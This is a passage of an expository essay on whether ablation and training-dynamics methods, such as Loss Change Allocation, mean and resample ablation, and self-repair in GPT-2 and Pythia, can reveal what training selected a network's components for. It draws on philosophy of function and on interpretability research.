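where $\nabla_c L$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to component $c$. Suppose that there are two components with one weight each, that their gradients are 3 and 1, and that $\eta = 0.1$. Their shares of the change are $-0.1 \times 3^2 = -0.9$ and $-0.1 \times 1^2 = -0.1$. The loss falls by about 1, and the first component gets nine times as much credit as the second.

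These figures are exact only if the slope stays the same throughout the step, and it usually doesn't. If the first component's part of the loss were $2w^2$, with $w = 0.75$, its gradient would be 3. But a step to $w = 0.45$ would lower the loss by only 0.72, because the slope gets gentler as $w$ decreases.

Loss Change Allocation, a method that Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, introduced, extends this accounting to a whole training run and to any optimiser. At each step $t$, weight $i$ receives the share

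$$A_{t,i} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}(w_t)\,\bigl(w_{t+1,i} - w_{t,i}\bigr)$$

where $L$ is the loss on the entire training set. A negative share means that the weight's movement helped, and a positive share means that it hurt. To allow for changing slopes, they average the gradient at the start, middle and end of the step, and they divide the step further if the error is still too large. The correction matters a great deal. Without it, the shares overstated the total fall in the loss by 75% in the best case and by more than 4,000% in the worst. With it, the error was below 0.3%.

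The method tracks how each weight's movements help or hurt during training. Lan and colleagues applied it to small image classifiers and found that, on average, only 50% to 58% of the weights helped at any given step. No group of weights accounted for most of the improvement throughout training, because each weight helped about half the time and hurt about half the time. In ResNet-20, a network for recognising objects in photographs, the average weight reversed direction about once every seven steps. To a first approximation, plain gradient descent on the full training set never produces a harmful movement, because each weight's contribution to the change in loss is proportional to minus the square of its slope. In practice, the slope on a small batch of examples may differ from the slope on the full set, momentum may carry a weight on in an old direction, or a step may overshoot.

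The movements of whole layers could also raise the loss. Over ten runs of ResNet-20, those of the first and last layers did so on balance, while those of all the other layers lowered it. When the researchers froze the last layer at its random starting values, the network ended up with a lower loss. They attribute this to a delay in the last layer's updates. With the usual momentum setting, each update relies on information that is nine steps old on average. When they gave the last layer fresher information than the rest, its movements began to lower the loss, and those of the neighbouring layers eventually began to raise it. How much a layer's movements raise or lower the loss therefore depends partly on how the other layers are moving.

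These results come from small networks that classify images, and the proportions may be different in a large transformer. But even there, nobody could recover the proportions from the starting and finished weights alone.

In the toy network, each weight's share of the change in loss depends on the route the weights take. Suppose they start at $w_1 = 9$ and $w_2 = 0$ and end at $w_1 = 9.5$ and $w_2 = 0.5$, so that the loss falls from 0.5 to zero. If both weights rise together, as they do under gradient descent, each gets a share of $-0.25$. If $w_1$ moves first and $w_2$ follows, the shares are $-0.375$ and $-0.125$, although the total is the same.

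### Credit for changing and credit for having

These shares credit a component for how it changed. Even a perfect record of them would therefore omit what the network gains by having the component, which is what a claim about function concerns.

In the toy network, gradient descent gives $w_1$ and $w_2$ equal credit. Ablating $w_2$ by setting it to zero leaves an output of 9.5 and a loss of only 0.125, while ablating $w_1$ leaves an output of 0.5 and a loss of about 45. The network therefore depends overwhelmingly on $w_1$, even though most of its value was there before training began.

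The last layer of ResNet-20 is an example of this in a real network. Changes to its weights during training raised the loss on balance. But every output passes through that layer, so the network can't classify images without it, and it would rank as indispensable in an ablation.

A component can also be useful without changing during training. *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* (Frank, 2024) describes reservoir networks, whose internal connections are random and stay fixed. As the network takes in a changing signal, its internal state retains traces of earlier inputs. Training only fits a formula that computes a prediction from that state. In Frank's example, a random network of 20 nodes is enough to predict a complicated signal a short way ahead. The nodes have a causal role in the prediction, even though training never changed the connections between them.

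A useful component may also owe its form to pressures unrelated to its present use. When one set of weights serves several uses, its gradient is the sum of the gradients from all of them. Suppose that increasing a shared weight would help with copying, contributing $-3$ to the gradient of the loss, and would harm the handling of pronouns, contributing $+1$. The total is $-2$, so gradient descent increases the weight. Someone who saw only that the weight grew and that it affects pronouns could easily conclude that it grew because of its effect on pronouns. Lan and colleagues partly addressed this by calculating separate shares for each class of image, which shows what kind of example a weight's movement helped with.

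Researchers can measure how an update changes a network's makeup, as well as the value of that change. *Training, learning and inference* (2026) runs a network from a given state with and without a recorded update, and compares how much the network relies on each component. It also records whether the update made components more or less necessary and whether it changed the backup available if one fails. A series of these comparisons during training would come closer to a history of a component's contribution than a list of weight changes would.

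### Several levels at which selection could act

The word "training" covers several ways that developers shape a model, and some of them look much more like selection than others.

| Level | What varies | What counts as success | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Nothing that actually exists; the gradient describes nearby settings of the weights | Low loss on general text | The adjusted weights |
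| Fine-tuning | The same | Low loss on narrower text | The adjusted weights |
| Reinforcement learning | The responses that the model samples | A high reward | The tendency to give such responses |
| Choice among runs | Whole networks | Good results on the developers' tests | The chosen network and its copies |

Pretraining and fine-tuning on example answers use the same update rule, so the case for calling them selection is equally strong or weak. Their data differ, so different effects may reduce the loss. If pretraining built a head because it copied names, fine-tuning may then adjust that head on examples where copying is unhelpful.

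Reinforcement learning supplies the variation that pretraining lacks. The model samples a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the response receives a reward $R(y)$, and in the simplest version the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\bigl(R(y) - b\bigr)\,\nabla \log p_w(y \mid x)$$

where $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward. A response that does better than the baseline becomes more probable, and one that does worse becomes less probable. This closely resembles the infant and its cries, which Garson counts as selection. But the variants are responses, not heads. The gradient still decides by calculation how each head should change to make a response more or less likely.

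Choosing among training runs is the clearest case of selection. If developers train ten networks from different random starting points and keep the one that is best at arithmetic, the process has real variants, a difference in success, and retention. If they release the chosen weights and other people copy and fine-tune them, it also has something like reproduction. A developer could even select a reservoir network by generating many random ones and keeping the best, although no training step would alter its connections. But developers keep or discard whole networks, so a component may survive only because it happened to be in the best network.

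The levels can also conflict. Pretraining may strengthen a head because it repeats earlier text, and reinforcement learning may then weaken it because raters dislike repetitive answers. Critics of Garson object that his theory allows one trait to have conflicting functions. For instance, a brain's reward system could have the evolved function of pursuing food and a learned function of pursuing cocaine instead. Garson accepts this and points out that the traditional theory also allows conflicts, since selection among groups can oppose selection among individuals.

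### A working definition

Gradient descent does not select among mechanisms as natural selection selects among organisms. It has no population of rival networks, and it is at best doubtful that a network's components form a population either. Still, it shares with natural selection the feature that made selected-effect functions worth having: a component's past effect can be part of the reason that the component is there now. That is enough for a definition that researchers could test. A component has the selected-effect function of producing effect E, in a stated training run and up to a stated checkpoint, if and only if

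- the component, or an earlier and perhaps much weaker version of it, produced E during the run;
- producing E improved whatever the process was then favouring, such as the loss, the reward or a developer's test result; and
- because of that improvement, the process strengthened the component or protected it from changes that would have weakened it, which is part of the reason that the checkpoint contains it.

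Someone who reserves "selection" for populations can call this a trained-effect function instead. The evidence for it would be the same.

The third condition excludes weights that persist merely because nothing moved them. It also excludes a layer that developers froze at its random starting values, however much the network depends on it. The definition also makes functions relative to a stage of training. Suppose pretraining built a head because it copied text, and fine-tuning then preserved it only because it linked pronouns to names. Training selected the head for copying during pretraining, but not during fine-tuning.

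## What does ablating a finished network measure?

A researcher who ablates part of a finished network has to choose the component, the replacement for its output, the inputs and a metric, which is a number that records how well the network did. The ablation effect is the difference in the average metric between normal runs and runs with the replacement:

$$\text{effect}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\,m(x)\,] - \mathbb{E}_{x,r}\,[\,m(x;\, c \leftarrow r)\,]$$

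Here $x$ is an input from the chosen set, $m(x)$ is the metric in a normal run, and $m(x;\, c \leftarrow r)$ is the metric when $r$ replaces the output of component $c$. If a higher metric is better, a positive effect means the network did worse without the component. If the metric is the loss, the sign is reversed.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used ablations to study how the language model GPT-2 small continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Their main metric was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, where a logit is the raw score a network gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

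The result of an ablation can depend on the size of the component removed. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers contains an MLP layer, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. The network still performed well when Wang and colleagues disabled any single MLP layer except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they disabled all the later ones together. Someone who had tried only single layers might have concluded that the MLP layers after the first contributed nothing.

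A component's activity on the relevant inputs is a poor guide to its importance, though researchers often single out components on that basis. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, reviews studies that compared single neurons' selectivity, or how sharply they respond to particular stimuli, with the network's performance. Selectivity mattered far less than neuroscientists have tended to assume, and strong selectivity sometimes accompanied worse performance. Ablating a component at least tests whether the rest of the network uses its activity.

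### Choosing the replacement

An invented network shows how much the replacement matters. It predicts which of two equally common tokens, X or Y, comes next. One component outputs 11 when X comes next and 9 when Y does. The rest of the network subtracts 10 and uses the result, 1 or −1, as the logit of X minus the logit of Y. This gives the right token a probability of 73%, for an average loss of 0.31.

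| Replacement | What the rest of the network receives | Average loss | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 for X, 9 for Y | 0.31 | – |
| Zero | Always 0 | 5.00 | 4.69 |
| Mean | Always 10 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Resampled | 11 or 9 at random | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Optimal constant | Always 10 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

All four replacements remove the same information, yet zero ablation appears to do about twelve times as much damage as mean ablation. The component never outputs zero in a normal run, and forcing it to do so makes the network almost certain of Y, so it is badly wrong whenever X comes next. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a component's average output. They also found the results noisy in practice.

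Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of set matters too. In the sentences about Mary and John, one name always occurs twice, so an average over them would preserve the information that a name had been repeated, which helps with the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

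Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) classes it as an "interchange intervention", which uses only values that actual inputs produce. However, a resampled output can be misleading. In the invented network, it favours the wrong token half the time, which is worse than favouring neither.

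Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing a component's output with whichever constant gives the ablated network the lowest expected loss. On the inputs used to find it, this constant can't raise the loss more than zero or the mean would, since those are constants too. Optimal ablation therefore measures how well the network can perform without the component's information when the replacement itself adds as little loss as possible. Li and Janson report that it leads to smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods do.

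### How inputs and metric fix the capacity

Cummins defines a part's function relative to some capacity of the system that contains it. In an ablation experiment, the inputs and the metric determine which capacity that is.

Suppose one head in GPT-2 small signals that a name comes next, without favouring either name. Ablating it would lower both names' logits equally and leave the difference at 3.56, but the probability of "Mary" would fall. The head contributes to the capacity to predict a name, but not to the capacity to choose the right one. A researcher who measured only the logit difference would miss this contribution.

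A metric can also make a useful component look harmful. Wang and colleagues found two heads that push against the right name, so removing their direct influence on the output raises the logit difference. They speculate that these heads help the network hedge, because a confident mistake greatly increases the loss. If so, the heads interfere with the capacity that the logit difference measures but contribute to the capacity to keep the loss low over text in general.

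The inputs matter just as much. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the network gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time. They had explained the network's capacity to complete sentences in which only the wrong name occurs twice. Averaging over very varied inputs can hide a contribution altogether. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that heads tend to make a large direct difference to only a few tokens, so for many of their measurements they used the 2% of tokens on which a head contributed most.

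### When another component makes up the loss

Even with well-chosen inputs, an ablation can greatly understate what a component does. Suppose that component A adds 2.0 to the score for the right answer, a later component B adds 0.5, and the rest of the network adds 0.5. When a researcher removes A, B adds 2.1 instead of 0.5, so the score falls by only 0.4.

| Run | A adds | B adds | The rest adds | Score |
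|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ablated | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| A ablated | 0 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| B ablated | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing A worsens performance by 0.4, and removing B by 0.5. B therefore ranks above A in single ablations, although A contributes four times as much in a normal run. Removing both worsens performance by 2.5, far more than 0.9, the sum of the separate effects.

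Interpretability researchers call B's response self-repair. It involves no learning and happens within a single forward pass, the calculation that takes the network from an input to an output. B does something different because it receives different input.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish two quantities that self-repair drives apart. A component's direct effect is what it changes in the output when everything else is held at its normal value. Its total effect also includes the way later components respond, and this is what an ordinary ablation measures. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between the two changes:

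$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

In the example, removing A lowers the score by 0.4, while removing only its direct effect lowers the score by 2.0. The self-repair is the difference, 1.6, which equals the rise in B's contribution. On Cummins's account, A has a function in producing the answer even though B can largely replace it, just as the left kidney has a function in a person with two healthy kidneys.

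### Self-repair in real networks

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair by accident. They had traced the choice of "Mary" to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, they disabled all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

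They then looked for heads that now affected the output directly, and picked the eight with the most influence. Four of these backup heads behaved much like name movers even before the ablation. The others did different things, such as copying both names equally. The name "backup" may also be misleading, because Rushing and Nanda report that on more varied text these heads sometimes move names without any ablation.

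Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which could lead the remaining parts to work without them. McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. Later layers still compensated. The effect was strongest around the middle of the network, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may have contributed to GPT-2 small's backup heads.

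The compensation that McGrath and colleagues measured came from two sources. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more to the top answer's score, as B does in the example. In other cases, a later MLP layer that normally lowered that score lowered it less. Suppose that component P adds 2.0 to the score and component N subtracts 1.4 in response, for a net gain of 0.6. If a researcher removes P, N no longer subtracts anything, and the score falls by only 0.6. The ablation effect is as small as it would be if another component had taken over P's work, even though none has.

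Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. In one experiment, they ablated each head of Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens of the kind of text it was trained on. Many heads showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the loss, so the network did better without a head that had been helping.

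Part of the repair comes from a step that does nothing except rescale. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the sum of all its components' outputs by a number $S$ that reflects the size of that sum. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer with nothing else downstream, the change in the right token's logit is

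$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If the logit was 15, the head's direct effect was 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

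More recent work suggests that components routinely oppose one another even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often pushed in the direction of the missing contribution, especially early in the network. They caution that this response to removal may have a separate cause. They found no such correction in GPT-2, so it is unlikely to explain that model's backup heads.

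Ablation is still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so researchers can often identify them even when self-repair hides much of their effect. Borderline components are the easiest to misjudge. Rushing and Nanda also mention, as an informal observation, that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired. If that is right, ablation is more reliable for studying the mechanism that completes repeated sequences than the one that chooses between Mary and John.

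### Knockouts with no visible effect

Geneticists face a similar problem when they delete a gene and the organism seems fine. Deleting most single genes from baker's yeast has no obvious effect on cells grown in a rich medium. In *The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast* (2008), Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues grew the deletion strains under many chemical and environmental stresses, and nearly every deletion affected growth in at least one condition.

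A head that makes no difference to one set of sentences may matter a great deal for computer code or another language. The claim that a head does nothing covers every input the network might receive, and no experiment tests them all. But testing more varied inputs won't always help. If two heads can replace each other on every input, only ablating both will reveal what they contribute.

The comparison is limited because a yeast cell has to grow without the deleted gene and has time to adjust the activity of its other genes. An ablated network has only the rest of one forward pass, with fixed weights, so any compensation must come from abilities that its other components already have.

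### Damage without a specific role

An ablation can also make a component look more specialised than it is. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the chip from an early games console and disabled its transistors one at a time, checking whether each of three video games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games. The chip's transistors carry out elementary operations, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game, but a researcher who saw only the ablation results might conclude that some of them were specialised for Donkey Kong.

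On Cummins's account, such a transistor has a function in running Donkey Kong, but that function is to contribute one small step in an addition, not to run the game. We can't identify what a part does just from knowing which behaviour fails without it.

Other damage is even weaker evidence of a component's role. The first MLP layer of GPT-2 small was the only one whose removal seriously harmed performance on the names task. But every later layer receives information from it, so removing it might well harm almost everything the network does. Running the same ablation on unrelated tasks would test this.

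Unnatural activations are harder to rule out. Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce, and the network was never trained to respond sensibly to such states. Resampling reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The component did produce the inserted output on some input, but that output may never occur alongside what the other components are doing now. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the rescaling step fixed.

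A better test is to predict a particular change in the network's output instead of checking only whether performance drops. If a name mover copies the indirect object, then inserting its output from a sentence where the answer is "Anne" should shift the network towards "Anne". General disruption would be unlikely to produce that shift. Geiger and colleagues base their account of computation on such matches between predicted and observed effects. They hold that a network implements an algorithm when interventions on the network's parts have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm's steps.

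### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Researchers also use ablation to test whole circuits, by disabling everything outside a proposed circuit and checking whether what remains still produces the behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one circuit can pass such a test. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

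They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. For each circuit, they then looked for readings of its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' activity. Each circuit had 535.8 such readings on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations for one simple behaviour.

Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit, Méloux and colleagues took two different algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons whose responses to interventions matched the steps of each. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 matches in total. So the test that Geiger and colleagues favour, though more demanding than checking for damage, doesn't guarantee a unique answer either.

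This exhaustive count in small networks doesn't prove that all networks behave the same way, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may differ. Still, the number of explanations grew quickly as they widened the network. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The number of explanations fell when they trained one network on several tasks, which gives some reason to hope for fewer in a model that does many things.

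Wang and colleagues had already met the problem in a language model. Their circuit of 26 heads achieved 87% of the full network's logit difference, but a simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's logit, did about as well. They therefore added a stricter test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full network to perform alike when the same heads are disabled in both. The 26-head circuit passed when they chose the heads at random or by type. When they searched for the heads whose removal would make the two differ most, they found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference, which showed that something outside the circuit was still contributing to the task.

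Cummins can accept that the same part has different functions in different analyses. But he requires an analysis to explain adequately how the system exercises the capacity being analyzed, and a circuit that reproduces the right outputs may not be the one that normally produces them.

### From an effect to a function

Neuroscientists have more experience inferring functions from interventions, and *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* (Mace, 2025) examines how they do it. One example concerns the dentate gyrus, part of a brain region involved in memory. Researchers labelled the cells there that were active while mice explored one place, then reactivated those cells while giving the mice shocks somewhere else. The mice froze in fear when they returned to the first place, even though they had never been shocked there. The researchers concluded that the cells store memories.

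Mace counts at least six functions consistent with the result. The cells might store the whole memory or part of it, hold an index to a memory stored elsewhere, keep similar memories apart, complete a memory from a fragment, or help another region do one of these things. Storage seemed the natural interpretation largely because earlier research had led people to look for stored memories there.

She prefers "subtractive analysis", in which researchers vary the experiment so that rival functions predict different results. In a later study, switching off the dentate gyrus didn't stop mice from recalling a place where they had received shocks. But if the mice had previously visited a similar, harmless place, switching off the region made them freeze less in the dangerous one. The researchers took this to mean that the dentate gyrus helps mice tell similar places apart.

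Mace identifies two obstacles to assigning functions. The first is that neuroscientists can't hold the rest of a brain circuit steady while they alter one part. This problem is much less serious for artificial networks, because anyone with the weights can alter one part, keep the rest fixed, and repeat the same input as often as they like. The second is that researchers have to think of candidate functions before they can test them, which is still true for artificial networks.

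The name "induction head" could easily mislead a researcher studying GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found two induction heads in the circuit for the names task. Both pass the usual test on repeated random tokens, so a researcher who ablated them and saw performance fall might assume that they were copying the token that followed last time. Copying that token would not help here, because the word after the first "John" is "went". Wang and colleagues tested what information these two heads, and two others that detect repeated names, pass on. Replacing the four heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the earlier name was in a different position did nearly as much harm as disrupting the heads they feed into, but using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions did very little.

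In this circuit, the induction heads contribute by indicating where the repeated name first occurred. An ablation with a realistic replacement could have shown that they affect performance on the task, which is good evidence that they have some causal role in it. Researchers needed experiments that separated the name's position from its identity to find out what that role is.

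## Can ablating a finished network show what training selected for?

Suppose that careful ablations have shown that an attention head contributes to copying repeated text. It is tempting to conclude that training selected the head for copying. The case against drawing that conclusion takes four steps:

1. The result of an ablation depends only on the finished weights, the ablation procedure and the test inputs.
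2. Two networks could have identical weights even though training selected a head for copying in one of them and not in the other.
3. Every ablation, on every set of inputs, would then give the same result for both networks.
4. So no ablation result, and no collection of ablation results, can prove that training selected the head for copying.

The first step follows from the definition of an ablation effect, which doesn't refer to the past. If the procedure draws replacement values at random, the two networks still have the same average results. The argument therefore depends on whether such a pair of networks is possible. The same problem arises for an accidental double of a human body, but people can come much closer to building a double of a network.

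### Identical weights, different histories

In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without using training text or gradients. One of their programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x", so after "xacx" it outputs one half. The compiler breaks the program into operations and computes which values each can produce. It then turns operations on single positions into MLP layers and operations that move information between positions into attention heads. Finally, it assigns these blocks to layers and writes out the weights.

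In the compiled network, an MLP layer marks each "x" and one attention head averages the marks. Without the head, the network couldn't compute the fraction, so the head has a causal-role function. But training didn't select it for anything, because nobody trained the network. Lindner and colleagues say that weights like these "could, in principle, be learned". If a training run produced exactly the same weights, no one could distinguish the trained network from the compiled one by ablation.

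However, the match must not come from copying. If someone typed in a trained network's weights one by one, the new network would have its heads because of the original's training. On Millikan's account, a copy can have the same function as its original for that reason.

The compiled network also shows how an ablation that has no effect can mislead. The network has four layers but needs only two, because the compiler always starts with an attention layer and alternates attention and MLP layers. The first and last layers do nothing and never had a use. A researcher who ablated them and saw no effect might mistake them for vestiges of layers that were once useful.

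In practice, this network is easy to tell from a trained one, because the compiler reserves a separate part of the network's internal state for each variable, which makes the weights unusually sparse. Other hand-built networks behave like trained ones but have different weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how an image-recognition network called InceptionV1 detects curves, then built their own curve-detecting neurons from scratch. These responded to curves of many sizes and orientations in roughly the same way as the trained neurons.

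A public contest run by Dimitris Papailiopoulos asks for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. In April 2026, the smallest entry with hand-written weights had 10 parameters, and the smallest trained entry had 62. Both got every test addition right. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that an AI research agent has since designed a five-parameter network from the contest's rules alone, and that it got all 10,010 test additions right. Accuracy can't show which of these networks came from training, but size gives a clue. The contest page attributes the size gap to the fact that hand-written networks don't need to be discoverable by gradient descent.

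Two training runs on different data can also lead to the same weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) examines developers' claims to have removed the influence of someone's data from a model. Each training step uses only the average gradient over a small batch of examples, and a different batch can have almost the same average. Because computers store weights with limited precision, the two batches can produce exactly the same weights. A dishonest developer could therefore replace the batches that contained the person's data and present a training record that leads to the same model without it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that no one can prove from the finished weights which data a developer used.

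Their result doesn't show that someone could replace all the repetitive text in a large training set with text that never repeats, which a copying head without a history of copying would probably require. Such coincidences are also very rare unless someone arranges them. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit (2025) calculated the share of possible data points that would reproduce a given gradient to within a tolerance $\epsilon$. Under mild assumptions, that share shrinks like $\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of a data point and $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which changing the point barely affects the gradient. If $d - r$ is 100, halving the tolerance divides the share by $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$.

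Even when finished networks don't match exactly, they can be consistent with more than one training history. Naomi Saphra gives an example in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), her term for studying only a model's final state. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers from different random seeds and found that the results fell into clusters that generalised differently. Each run may have become trapped in its own region of possible weights, or one cluster may have consisted of slower runs that would eventually have joined the other. The finished classifiers were consistent with both explanations, and checkpoints from during training were needed to show that some runs were trapped.

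### How much the weights can reveal

Information theory gives a more exact version of the argument. Let $H$ be the network's history, $W$ its finished weights and $R$ the result of an ablation. History affects the result only by way of the weights, so the three form a chain:

$$H \to W \to R$$

For any such chain, a theorem called the data-processing inequality says that

$$I(H;R) \le I(H;W)$$

Here $I(H;R)$ is the mutual information between history and result, which is the average amount by which learning the result reduces our uncertainty about the history. It is measured in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally probable answers. The inequality means that an ablation can't reveal more about a network's history than the weights contain.

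This assumes that the researcher didn't use knowledge of the history to design the experiment. Suppose a researcher knows that the training text contained no computer code, then finds that ablating a head harms only code prediction. The researcher can conclude that training didn't select the head for predicting code, but only because they knew what was in the training text.

The inequality sets an upper limit, which would be zero only if every history were equally likely to produce any given weights. The addition contest suggests that they aren't equally likely. A ten-parameter adder could have come from a lucky training run, but anyone who knew the contest would bet that a person had written it. The four-step argument rules out proof of a network's history, because one pair of identical networks with different histories is enough to refute a claim of proof. Ablation could still provide evidence,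 which depends on how often each kind of history leads to a given result.

Researchers have found traces of training history in finished language models. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on six sets of facts about famous people, one set after another. They gave each person a made-up name so that the model couldn't draw on its earlier training. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to distinguish people in the first set from people in the last. The probe was right more than 90% of the time, even about people left out of its own training examples. When the model was trained on all six sets mixed together from the start, probes did no better than chance.

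The trace remained after 30 more passes through all the facts in mixed order, although accuracy fell to about 63%, against 50% for guessing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may have put no pressure on the model to remove a harmless distinction. The trace carries some information about when the model learned a fact, but not about why it acquired a mechanism. It also mostly reflects the latest exposure, since retraining on an early set moved that set to the recent end of the scale. Still, it shows that the information limit for finished networks can be well above zero.

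### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem shows how much an ablation result should change someone's mind. Let $S$ be the claim that training selected a head for copying, and $E$ the result of ablating the head:

$$P(S \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(E \mid S)\,P(S) + P(E \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)}$$

In a hypothetical set of 200 heads, training selected 100 for copying. Ablation has a large effect on copying for 80 of the selected heads and for 40 of the others, which might be co-opted parts. A head picked at random has a 0.5 probability of having been selected for copying. If ablating it has a large effect, that probability rises to 0.67, because training selected 80 of the 120 heads with large effects. If the effect is not large, the probability falls to 0.25, because training selected 20 of the remaining 80 heads.

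Self-repair weakens this evidence. If it hides the effect for more of the selected heads, so that only 50 show a large effect, a null result lowers the probability only to 50 out of 110, or about 0.45.

| Selected heads with a large effect | Other heads with a large effect | Probability of selection after a large effect | After a null result | Average information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.12 bits |
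| 50% | 40% | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.007 bits |
| 50% | 25% | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.05 bits |

In the last row, self-repair hides the same proportion of effects in both groups. A large effect is still twice as common among selected heads, so it is as good evidence of selection as it was before. The strength of the evidence depends on this ratio, so a researcher needs to know how often self-repair hides effects in both groups.

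The starting probability matters as much as the ablation. If only one head in ten was selected for copying, then with the original percentages, a large effect raises the probability from 0.10 to just 0.18. Claims about unusual behaviours start from a similarly low probability, because training is unlikely to have selected a head for something that rarely came up. A network's present abilities also aren't a reliable guide to what came up in training. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of an image generator that produced pictures of SpongeBob although its carefully collected training images didn't include him.

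Ablating the same head on five batches of similar sentences, rather than one, makes a researcher surer of the head's present effect but barely changes the probability that training selected the head for that effect. The results all depend on the same weights, so a co-opted head that matters for copying in the first batch will almost certainly matter in the other four. If the five results were independent, and each were twice as probable with selection as without it, they would raise the probability of selection from 0.5 to 0.97.

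### Where could the percentages come from?

To estimate these percentages, researchers would need many networks whose histories they already knew, including some in which the head had a large effect without having been selected for it. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) partly meets this need with 46 small models trained on arithmetic, 29 of which were more than 99.99% accurate. The accurate models all shared the same basic circuit but differed in which heads did each job and in how much redundancy they had. Ablating a head that does a given job might therefore have a large effect in one accurate model and a small effect in another. Counting how often each happens would give an estimate for selected mechanisms, but not for unselected ones.

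The same study gives reason for caution about mechanisms with several uses. Models that learned both addition and subtraction used their addition circuitry for subtraction too, whether they learned the two tasks from scratch or started from a model that could already add. In the models that started as adders, the circuitry arose before subtraction could have influenced it. Ablating the circuitry should harm subtraction in both groups. If it does, the result is about equally probable under either history and is almost no evidence about how the circuitry arose.

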